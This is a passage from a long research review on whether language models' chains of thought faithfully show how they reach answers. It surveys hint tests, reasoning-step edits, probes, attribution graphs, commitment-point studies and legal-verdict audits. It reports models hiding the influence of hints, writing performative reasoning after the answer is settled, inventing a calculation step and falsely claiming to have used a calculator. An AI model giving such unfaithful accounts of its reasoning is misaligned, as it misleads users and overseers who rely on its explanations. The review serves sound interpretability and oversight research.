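Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is weaker. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3, a small Google model, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses and the professor hint. They take the increase as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time but only sometimes appears in the text. But if the model ever mentions the hint, the chance of at least one mention will rise with more responses. If one response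 in ten mentions it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, whether or not the hint shaped the other nine. On the small models, the chance barely rose for the other two kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava read this as support for their account, but a very low rate of mentions would produce the same result. A user who reads only one response also won't see a mention that appears only in others.

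Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main reason for the omissions either. Young notes that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Zaman and Srivastava also had trouble measuring whether responses acknowledged the hint. When they checked their automatic judge against their own labels, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. Some of the reasoning they counted as not mentioning the hint must therefore have mentioned it. They repeated two of their other tests on responses that contained no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

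Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount is still dangerous. This reply concerns risk and doesn't answer the objection about what the tests measure. Their completeness condition answers it better because it requires an explanation to disclose only the critical factors, and a hint that changed the answer is one of them. Zaman and Srivastava say that insisting on the hint ranks some factors above others, which moves the test towards judging plausibility. But researchers single out the hint because adding it changed the answer, not because readers would expect to see it.

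Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "faithful". Reasoning that passes on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint does affect the answer, but it is incomplete. The omission can matter more than the effect to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer, because the argument appears to rest on evidence when the model would not have made it without the hint. Some reasoning also includes invented steps. When researchers traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem with a hinted answer, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up a step to fit.

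### What a high acknowledgement rate would leave open

Barez and colleagues point out that even if a model acknowledged every hint that changed its answer, its other steps might have had no effect on the answer, and it might have left out other important factors. For example, a model could admit that it followed a professor's opinion and then add three paragraphs of argument that had no effect on its answer.

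The result also would not necessarily carry over from planted hints to ordinary influences. A hint is a conspicuous sentence that often has nothing to do with the subject of the question, while a candidate's gender is a normal part of a job application. The rates in Young's study vary by more than 40 points between kinds of hint, so there is little reason to expect the same rate for an untested influence. In a legal case, worrying influences include the identity of the parties and irrelevant facts. Testing whether they affect the verdict requires changing them in the case itself.

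Zaman and Srivastava warn that if hint tests become a target, developers may train models to mention hints, which would raise the rate without making the rest of the reasoning more faithful. Models can also learn to mention hints from published tests. Chua and Evans worried that newer models had been trained on the black-square cue, which had been public since March 2024, so they added a version with white squares. The reasoning models acknowledged the new cue about as often as the old one, so memorising the old test probably did not explain their results.

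## Tests that change the written steps

In a hint test, researchers change the question and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change. They can also keep the question the same, change the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably didn't use that reasoning to reach it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning in four ways. They tested an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and the researchers treated each sentence as a step.

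### Four edits

The simplest edit cuts the reasoning short. The researchers gave the model none of the reasoning, then only the first sentence, then the first two and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the answer depends on the whole argument, it should often change when part of the argument is missing. On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning was probably post-hoc.

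Another edit inserts a mistake. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. A second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. A change like this is expected if the answer depends on the steps. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake in the sentences that followed.

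Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording of the steps carries information that helps the model but that a reader would miss. A second model, which could not see the question, reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the new version. Accuracy stayed almost the same, as expected if the meaning of the steps is what matters.

Finally, the researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with dots to test whether the model benefited only from the extra computation. The dots didn't help this model, which suggests that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. Dots have since raised the accuracy of some newer models.

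### How early the answer is settled

Lanham and colleagues summarise the first two tests with a number called the area over the curve. Suppose the chains of thought in two tasks have four sentences each, and the researchers record how often the model gives the same answer as it did with the full text:

| Share of the reasoning the model sees | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
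| Task A | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Task B | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measure is the area between this curve and the 100% line. In task A, the curve falls short of the line by 60, 60, 40, 20 and 0 points. With straight lines between these points, the average gap is 60 points in the first quarter of the reasoning, then 50, 30 and 10 in the other quarters, so the area is (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.375. In task B, the area is about 0.04, because the model's answer without any reasoning nearly always matches its final answer. When chains differ in length, the researchers calculate the area for each length and take a weighted average.

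These are their results:

| Task | Area, cutting short | Area, adding a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Change with steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
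| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | +0.8 |

The model's answers depended most on its written steps in algebra, followed by LogiQA, the two tasks where it did worst without them. A gain in accuracy is a poor guide to this dependence, since writing steps hardly improved the score on LogiQA. Presumably the steps corrected some LogiQA answers and made about as many others wrong.

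Larger models tended to rely on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, answers also changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. How much a model relies on its steps therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. The percentages are from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable and often write far longer chains of thought.

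### Changing an entry in a checklist

When researchers edit steps written in free prose, the right answer after the edit is often unclear. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student by marking six to eight statements true or false and adding up the set number of points each is worth. If the researchers change one entry from true to false, only one new grade is correct.

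They tested twelve open-weight models without extended reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Task | What the researchers changed | Answer matched the steps before the edit | Answer matched both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | Entries in the marking scheme | 85% | 75% |
| Fact-checking | Yes-or-no answers about the claim | 85% | 50% |
| Checking a statement against a table | The query that looks up the data | 57% | 47% |
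| Predicting a program's output | A value in the step-by-step trace | 66% | 24% |

Before the edit, the fact-checking answers looked as consistent with their steps as the chemistry grades did. They differed only after the edit, which fits the pattern that Lanham and colleagues found. The twelve models averaged 82% accuracy on the fact-checking task without writing any intermediate answers, so they could reach a verdict from the claim itself. They averaged only 27% on the chemistry grades, which are hard to guess without adding up the points. On the programming task, the answers of the largest model (235 billion parameters) matched its steps most often before the edit (74%), but they matched both before and after the edit in only 16% of cases. The model could apparently work out the output from the program and ignore the altered trace.

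Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by correcting its intermediate findings, such as a lawyer correcting its list of the elements of an offence.

Telling the models to prioritize the edited steps had little consistent effect, but having them pass the steps to a separate program that calculated the answer reduced the gap between the two columns to less than 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the models' difficulty with the calculation, but that explanation seems weak for the fact-checking task, where the calculation is simple. The program may have helped mainly because it kept them from choosing the verdict themselves.

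### Why an edit can mislead

An edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may change its answer because the text is strange. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that keeping only the first third of an explanation often cuts it off mid-sentence. When they cut at more natural places, the test's results changed noticeably. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) also treats unfamiliar input as a threat to the validity of faithfulness tests.

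Strange text tends to make reasoning look more influential than it is, but redundant steps cause the opposite error. Even if a model used a fact that it wrote down, it can recall the fact from its training or work it out again when someone deletes the sentence. The answer then stays the same, so the step wrongly appears irrelevant.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, addressed redundancy by erasing a step's content from the model itself. They adjusted the model's parameters to make the step's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers less likely, then asked the question again without a chain of thought. To check that they had not simply damaged the model, they confirmed that it still gave nearly the same answers to other questions.

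In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, erasing a step changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake in the text. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, erasing a step changed the answer in 39.6% of cases, and inserting a mistake changed it in 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues treat the erasure rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an answer may stay the same if the model has another line of reasoning that leads to it or if the erasure failed.

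This method tests whether the written steps describe knowledge the model relies on even when it answers directly. Unlike the edits by Lanham and colleagues, it can't show that the text influenced the answer, because the model answers without writing steps. A post-hoc explanation could pass, and would then describe fairly well why the model answered as it did. The test may also count too many chains as faithful, because a chain passes if erasing *any* step changes the answer, even a final sentence that only states the answer.

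Jia and colleagues leave both the text and the parameters alone. To measure whether the reasoning is complete, they block the attention that runs from the answer back to the prompt. To measure whether it is necessary, they block the attention from the answer to the reasoning. In each case, they compare the answer's probabilities with the unblocked ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

- completeness: D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), where a small shift is better
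- necessity: D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), where a large shift is better

To test sufficiency, the researchers show the reasoning to a separate model and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's representation, and what share of that sensitivity comes from tokens in the prompt and what share from tokens in the reasoning.

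These measures were checked by comparing two reasoning models on science questions with hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the answers it changed, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocked attention wrongly ranked DeepSeek higher. The correct rankings are weak evidence for the first two measures, since a meaningless measure would order two models correctly half the time. Blocking attention also doesn't isolate the effect of the written words. The hidden states at the reasoning positions already carry information from the prompt, so a hint can affect the answer through them without appearing in the text.

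### Steps that look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without altering any text. They restarted the model 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if the two rates differed by more than 10 percentage points.

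In one geometry problem, a model checked its work for errors twice. The first check, on whether it had set up the problem wrongly, did not change the probability of its final answer. The second found a wrong sign in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to expect one check to matter more than the other.

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of a small Qwen model's steps on mathematics problems. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could find them by reading the text. Models not trained for the task did poorly. The researchers then trained models to do it and examined the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest. When the original answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the limit of about 61% that sampling noise allows. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16%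 were, against a limit of 72%. Errors seem easier to spot than the steps that led to success. People may not do much better. In the study by Tutek and colleagues, human ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of erasing it.

A step can be essential and still not count as consequential. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The model has to work out each part, but restarting it before any part leads to the same answer, so no step changes the probability of that answer. For the same reason, they go too far in claiming that better models have effectively solved more problems before they begin writing. Their data show that the answer is predictable from the start, but the model may still need to write the steps to reach it.

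### Testing the tests

To check how well faithfulness tests work, Zaman and Srivastava created cases in which they knew which explanations were faithful. They gave one copy of a model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first copy, so a good test should score it higher for that copy than for the second.

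The table gives the share of pairs that each test ranked correctly, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Random scores would get 0.5.

| Test | Simple facts | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Cutting short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

Replacing the explanation with filler worked best, and it was the only test clearly better than chance on the harder questions. These figures come from tests that measure how far the answer's probability falls. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues did, every test scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on Qwen. Tests scored this way are therefore nearly useless for deciding whether a single explanation is faithful. The problem is less serious when comparing whole tasks, because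 those comparisons average over thousands of answers.

The benchmark works only if the model accepts the false information, and on questions about capital cities, the models often seemed not to. The explanations were short and mostly written for the benchmark, so the results may not apply to long chains of thought.

Researchers often use a language model to judge reasoning instead. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three such judges on 450 mathematical solutions, each with one step replaced by an illogical one. When asked about that step alone, the judges detected the problem in 83% to 95% of cases, but also rejected 10% to 30% of sound steps. Given the whole solution, they identified the exact step in only 56% to 68% of cases and reported errors in 40% to 55% of solutions that had none. Even after the researchers removed 70% of the steps from the middle of a solution, the judges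 rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4.

*C2-Faith* calls this faithfulness, but it concerns what Barez and colleagues call soundness. Finding every bad step would still not show which steps the model used. The choice of judge also matters. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that models can confidently approve their own reasoning when one step does not follow from another.

### When the model needs the steps

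A more general reason to trust some chains of thought is that the model fails at the task without them, so its correct answers must depend on the written steps. Long arithmetic is the clearest example. Findings published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and by Emmons and colleagues support this view. Du and colleagues summarise them as showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

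The argument doesn't show that every sentence of the reasoning mattered or that the reasoning is complete. Suppose a model needs written steps to add up several adjustments to a prison term, but picks a higher starting point because of the defendant's nationality and doesn't mention it. The written calculation does produce the final term, but the explanation leaves out why the term is longer. The argument also applies only to a particular model, since a more capable one may do the same calculation without writing it down.

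Models probably don't need written steps to predict the charge in an ordinary criminal case. GPT-3 named the right charge in most theft cases without any, and the BERT classifier, which can't write reasoning, came close to the best system. Somov and colleagues' fact-checking task may be a fair guide to such cases. Its verdict was also supposed to follow from a few yes-or-no findings, but the models could often reach the verdict without the findings and kept it when the findings changed.

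Harder legal questions don't automatically show that a model relies on its written steps, because the argument also requires the model to succeed once it writes them. GPT-3 got most negligent-injury cases wrong with or without a syllogism, and Qwen3-8B got most Chinese judicial exam questions wrong with or without IRAC. The argument therefore doesn't show why the models gave those answers.

Legal tasks that resemble long calculations, such as working out a limitation period with several interruptions or applying a rule with many nested exceptions, are the most likely to require written steps. Adding two sums of money to see whether a claim exceeds a threshold is too easy to require them. A law firm could test its own questions by running a sample with and without written reasoning. If the model does equally well without it, the model doesn't need the steps, so the firm can't use that need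 as a reason to believe they show how the model reached its answer.

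## Evidence from the model's internal states

The tests described so far change the question or the written steps and then check the answer. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its internal states while it is writing, to see whether they already indicate an answer it has not yet stated.

### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. They collect hidden states from many chains of thought, label each with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the classifier to predict that answer. The simplest kind computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is a hidden state, training sets W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into a probability for each possible answer. If the probe also predicts the answers for new chains, the hidden states contain information about the answer.

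The logit lens needs no training. To choose its next token, a model rescales the hidden state from its top layer and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Suppose the only possible tokens were "theft" and "robbery", with scores of 2.0 and 0.5 at layer 20. The lens would then give "theft" a probability of e² / (e² + e^0.5), or 82%. The lens can miss an answer that an early layer represents in a form the final matrix can't convert into token scores, so some variants add a correction for each layer.

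Both methods show only correlation. A hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes.

### Tracing a single answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of the computation behind one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The method has four steps:

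1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas.
2. For a given prompt, calculate how strongly the active features contribute to one another and to the output.
3. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.
4. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model to test the diagram.

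For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The graph alone is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. The swap intervened on the original model and showed that it used the intermediate step.

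When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add in a different way. The explanation was unfaithful, but the model wrote it after giving its answer, so it is not an example of unfaithful chain of thought.

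A trigonometry problem produced the second kind. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do directly, and the prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The correct value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. According to the graph, the model had found 0.8 by dividing the hinted 4 by 5. Suppressing the features on this path made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the hint, the reasoning ended at the new number. Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

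On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps. The model actually computed that the square root of 64 is 8, and a different hint did not change its answer.

One medical example is closer to legal work because the model had to classify a set of facts. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph showed that pre-eclampsia features were active before the model wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. An explanation written after the answer can therefore name a real cause, but this one was incomplete because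 it left out the alternative diagnosis that also appeared in the graph.

These examples are selected successes, as the graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it couldn't show why the model used the hint. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. At that rate, tracing a verdict on a full set of case facts was impractical.

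### Finding the commitment point

For long chains of thought, researchers often look only for the point where the model settles on its answer. They split the text into sentences and find the model's current answer after each one, either by decoding it from the hidden states or, as Lanham and colleagues did, by stopping the model there and making it answer immediately.

Suppose a model has to choose between two charges:

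| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | Robbery | Theft | Robbery | Theft | Theft | Theft | Theft |
| Probability of theft | 30% | 55% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 92% | 95% |

The commitment point is the earliest point after which the model's answer no longer changes. In this example it is sentence 3, because theft was also the model's top answer after sentence 1, but the model then switched back. Sadhu and colleagues apply this definition to verdicts in legal cases.

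Other definitions can give a different commitment point. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also requires a minimum margin between the two answers, measured in yes-or-no tasks by the difference between their log-probabilities. In the example, this difference is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.4 after sentence 3 and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 after sentence 4, so a minimum of 1 would move the commitment point to sentence 4. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looks for the largest single rise in the model's confidence, which is also at sentence 4.

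Forcing an answer is an intervention, but it shows only what the model would output if stopped at that point. The model might have revised that answer if it had continued.

### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding the current answer of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers trained probes, forced the models to answer early, and had another language model read the text so far and name the answer it indicated, if any. Linear probes did little better than chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which combine hidden states from many positions.

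One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's final answer a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative.

To measure it, they compared how fast accuracy rises during the reasoning for the probe and for the model that reads the text. The table gives the average difference in slope between the two accuracy curves. A figure near zero means the answer emerges in the text at about the same rate as in the hidden states.

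| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On MMLU's recall questions, the probe was accurate from the start, and predictions from the text became as accurate only later. On the harder science questions, both started near chance and improved together, at least for R1. Model size had a similar effect, since probes could predict the answers of larger models in the R1 family earlier than those of smaller ones on the same MMLU questions. Naming the charge in an ordinary theft case is probably more like answering the recall questions than the science questions.

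Remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider" usually reflected real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had less than half as many reconsiderations, reversals and sudden realisations per step as the others. On a question about Python, R1 was settling on an answer that fitted Python 2, then wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Across all responses, though, the researchers found that neither such remarks nor shifts in the probe's prediction consistently came first.

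Researchers may be able to decode an answer before the model has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often give the right answer to arithmetic problems straight after the prompt, but became less able to do so partway through the reasoning and reached stable commitment near the end. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) restarts three models from points within their reasoning on search problems, without forcing an answer, and counts how often the continuations reach the same final answer. The typical chain first reached 90% agreement 40% to 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the size of the problem.

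### Text written after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the models needed at least part of their reasoning for the rest. Even so, the models wrote much of their reasoning text after the answer had settled. Gemma 4 often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task.

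Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so a single sentence tended to decide the answer. The researchers call the text after this sentence epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems by up to 5 and checked how often the answer stayed the same:

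| Numbers changed | In the text before the answer settled | In the text after it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early text clearly mattered more, though the two tests were not quite equivalent. When the researchers changed the early numbers, they also removed the later text, so the model could not correct the errors there. They left the early text intact when they changed the later numbers. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so calling that text "epiphenomenal" is too strong.

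The later text may also be a check. If a model checks its answer and finds nothing wrong, the answer stays the same, and a test based on changes in confidence will classify the check as useless, even though it might have changed the answer if there had been an error. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some support for this reading. Models choosing moves on a grid typically settled on one around the middle of their reasoning, and words related to checking were 3.73 times as frequent after that point as before it. Scalena and colleagues also caution that their method doesn't rule out other uses for the later text.

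Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer internally with when it states the answer in its text, using nine models and seven benchmarks. They counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and the answer as stated once it had appeared in the text. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the logit lens probability had stopped changing while the model went on writing.

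Agreement of 61.9% does not mean that 61.9% of the reasoning was faithful, because the lens can match the text without detecting anything. If a model states its answer only in the last of ten steps, a lens that detected nothing would still match the text on the first nine. The check on the text can also be wrong, because it counts an answer as stated even if the model has only mentioned it as an option. Agreement varied between tasks, from 91.4% for one model on symbolic logic problems to 4.4% for another on ProsQA, a planning benchmark.

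Li and colleagues also intervened. When they replaced the text of steps written after commitment, accuracy hardly changed, whereas replacing other steps did more damage. In another test, they altered the hidden state h itself:

h̃ = h − α(h · d)d

Here d is the direction, of length 1, that raises the score of the answer's token. Setting α to 1 removes that part of the hidden state, and larger values push it in the opposite direction. The researchers tried values up to 10 and reported the strongest effect. For one model on ProsQA, this switched the answer between right and wrong in 11 of 20 cases. The direction evidently affects what the model writes. But removing it would make the model less likely to write that token even if the model had not settled on the answer earlier, so the test provides little evidence about when the model settled on it.

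Their results seem to conflict with those of Boppana and colleagues, because the internal and written timing matched less closely on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). That correlation depends mainly on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. The contrast between recall and graduate-level science is better supported, although it comes from two benchmarks that differ in subject as well as difficulty.

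### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

If unfaithful reasoning leaves a recognisable pattern in hidden states, software might detect it automatically. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, published such a method in October 2026. They use a variant of the logit lens,

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where the matrix J_ℓ estimates how a change at layer ℓ affects the top layer, both at the same position and at later ones. If J_ℓ leaves h_ℓ unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. The researchers find the words whose directions best separate faithful from unfaithful chains, measure how closely the hidden states align with those words across layers and over the course of the reasoning, and train a simple classifier on the results.

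Averaged over five datasets, the method's balanced accuracy was 0.749 with hidden states from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the other methods tested scored 0.655 and 0.644. On 354 algebra solutions, of which 81 were unfaithful, the Qwen3 version scored 0.765. If it were equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful solutions, it would catch 62 of the unfaithful ones but also flag 64 faithful ones, so about half of its warnings would be false.

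The labels are a more serious problem. One dataset contains 1,016 chains in which a model followed a misleading hint, and a chain is labeled faithful if its text acknowledges the hint. Expert annotators judged 1,304 chains in the other four datasets. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, a classifier trained on those judgments will partly learn what looks faithful to an expert.

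Wang and colleagues had the two small models read finished chains of thought, many of them written by other models, so the hidden states often did not come from the original computation. Their method can detect signs of unfaithfulness in the text that a small model often missed when asked to judge the same chains. But when another model wrote the chain, the method can't show how that model reached its answer.

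### Why the text and the computation differ

Barez and colleagues trace much of the problem to the way transformers work. A transformer processes information in many components at once, but it writes one word at a time. To solve 24 ÷ 3, it might recall the answer, use the multiplication table for 8 and calculate the quotient at the same time, then describe only a long division. Because some of these routes are redundant, another can take over when one is blocked. Researchers call this the Hydra effect, and it would explain why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged.

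This explains omissions well, but false descriptions less well. Computing in parallel doesn't prevent a model from writing "I estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately," which would describe both of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition paths. The model's reference to carrying the 1 is easier to explain by its training on people's explanations, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, and different training might correct it.

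Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation comes mainly from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, and may not apply to larger or differently trained models. They still expect the mismatch to persist because all transformers share the same basic design. The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku give some support to this expectation, since almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined involved several paths at once. None of these studies examined the strongest models of late 2026.

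## What drives a model's verdict in legal cases

Most of the tests described so far used mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions. In a legal case, researchers can change the law, the facts, the people involved or the lawyers' arguments, and see which changes affect the verdict. They can then check whether the model's written reasons mention the factors that affected it. Several large experiments have measured what changes the verdict, but few have also checked the written reasons.

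### Swapping the law

In 2026, Sadhu and colleagues published an audit of whether verdicts depend on the law that models cite. They kept the facts of each case the same, replaced the legal authority in the question with an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 30 cases per comparison. One of the seven, Legal-Δ-14B, is their reconstruction of a model trained for legal reasoning.

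In one example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. The model judges these facts twice, first under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The facts suggest a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so the verdict should change. A model that finds a violation both times may be basing its verdict mainly on whether the prison did something wrong rather than on the article.

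The researchers adapted the swap to each dataset:

| Dataset | What they swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR | The Convention article (8 for 3, or 6 for 14) | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| SCOTUS | The issue area, such as criminal procedure for economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI | The contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | The name of the cited case, for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

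The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. The high naming rate means little by itself, because the prompt told the models to name their authority and the question usually contained it. Most models repeated it in their first sentence.

### How often the verdict should change

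Two laws can correctly lead to the same verdict. If guards had also beaten the prisoner, there would be violations of both articles, and a baseless complaint would show a violation of neither. A low rate of change in the model's verdicts is therefore a bad sign only if the correct verdict changes more often.

For ContractNLI, the correct answers to the two questions differed for 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would have changed its answer for 40% of them. The models changed theirs slightly more often, for 43.3% to 50%. These figures are no evidence that the models ignored the obligation in the question.

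The CaseHOLD result is also weak evidence. The researchers changed only the name of the cited case. A lawyer could usually still pick out the right holding from the surrounding passage, so one would hope that the model's answer would rarely change. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant and that their test can't distinguish this from a model ignoring the citation.

The better test uses only cases where the two correct answers differ. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, but the actual rates were 50.0% to 66.7% on ContractNLI, 21.4% to 53.3% on ECHR and 33.3% to 66.7% on SCOTUS. These rates suggest that the verdicts often don't depend on the law, though ordinary mistakes also lower the rates.

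Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors on the two questions are independent. Because the correct answers are opposites, its verdict changes when it gets both right or both wrong. The probability of this is

a² + (1 − a)².

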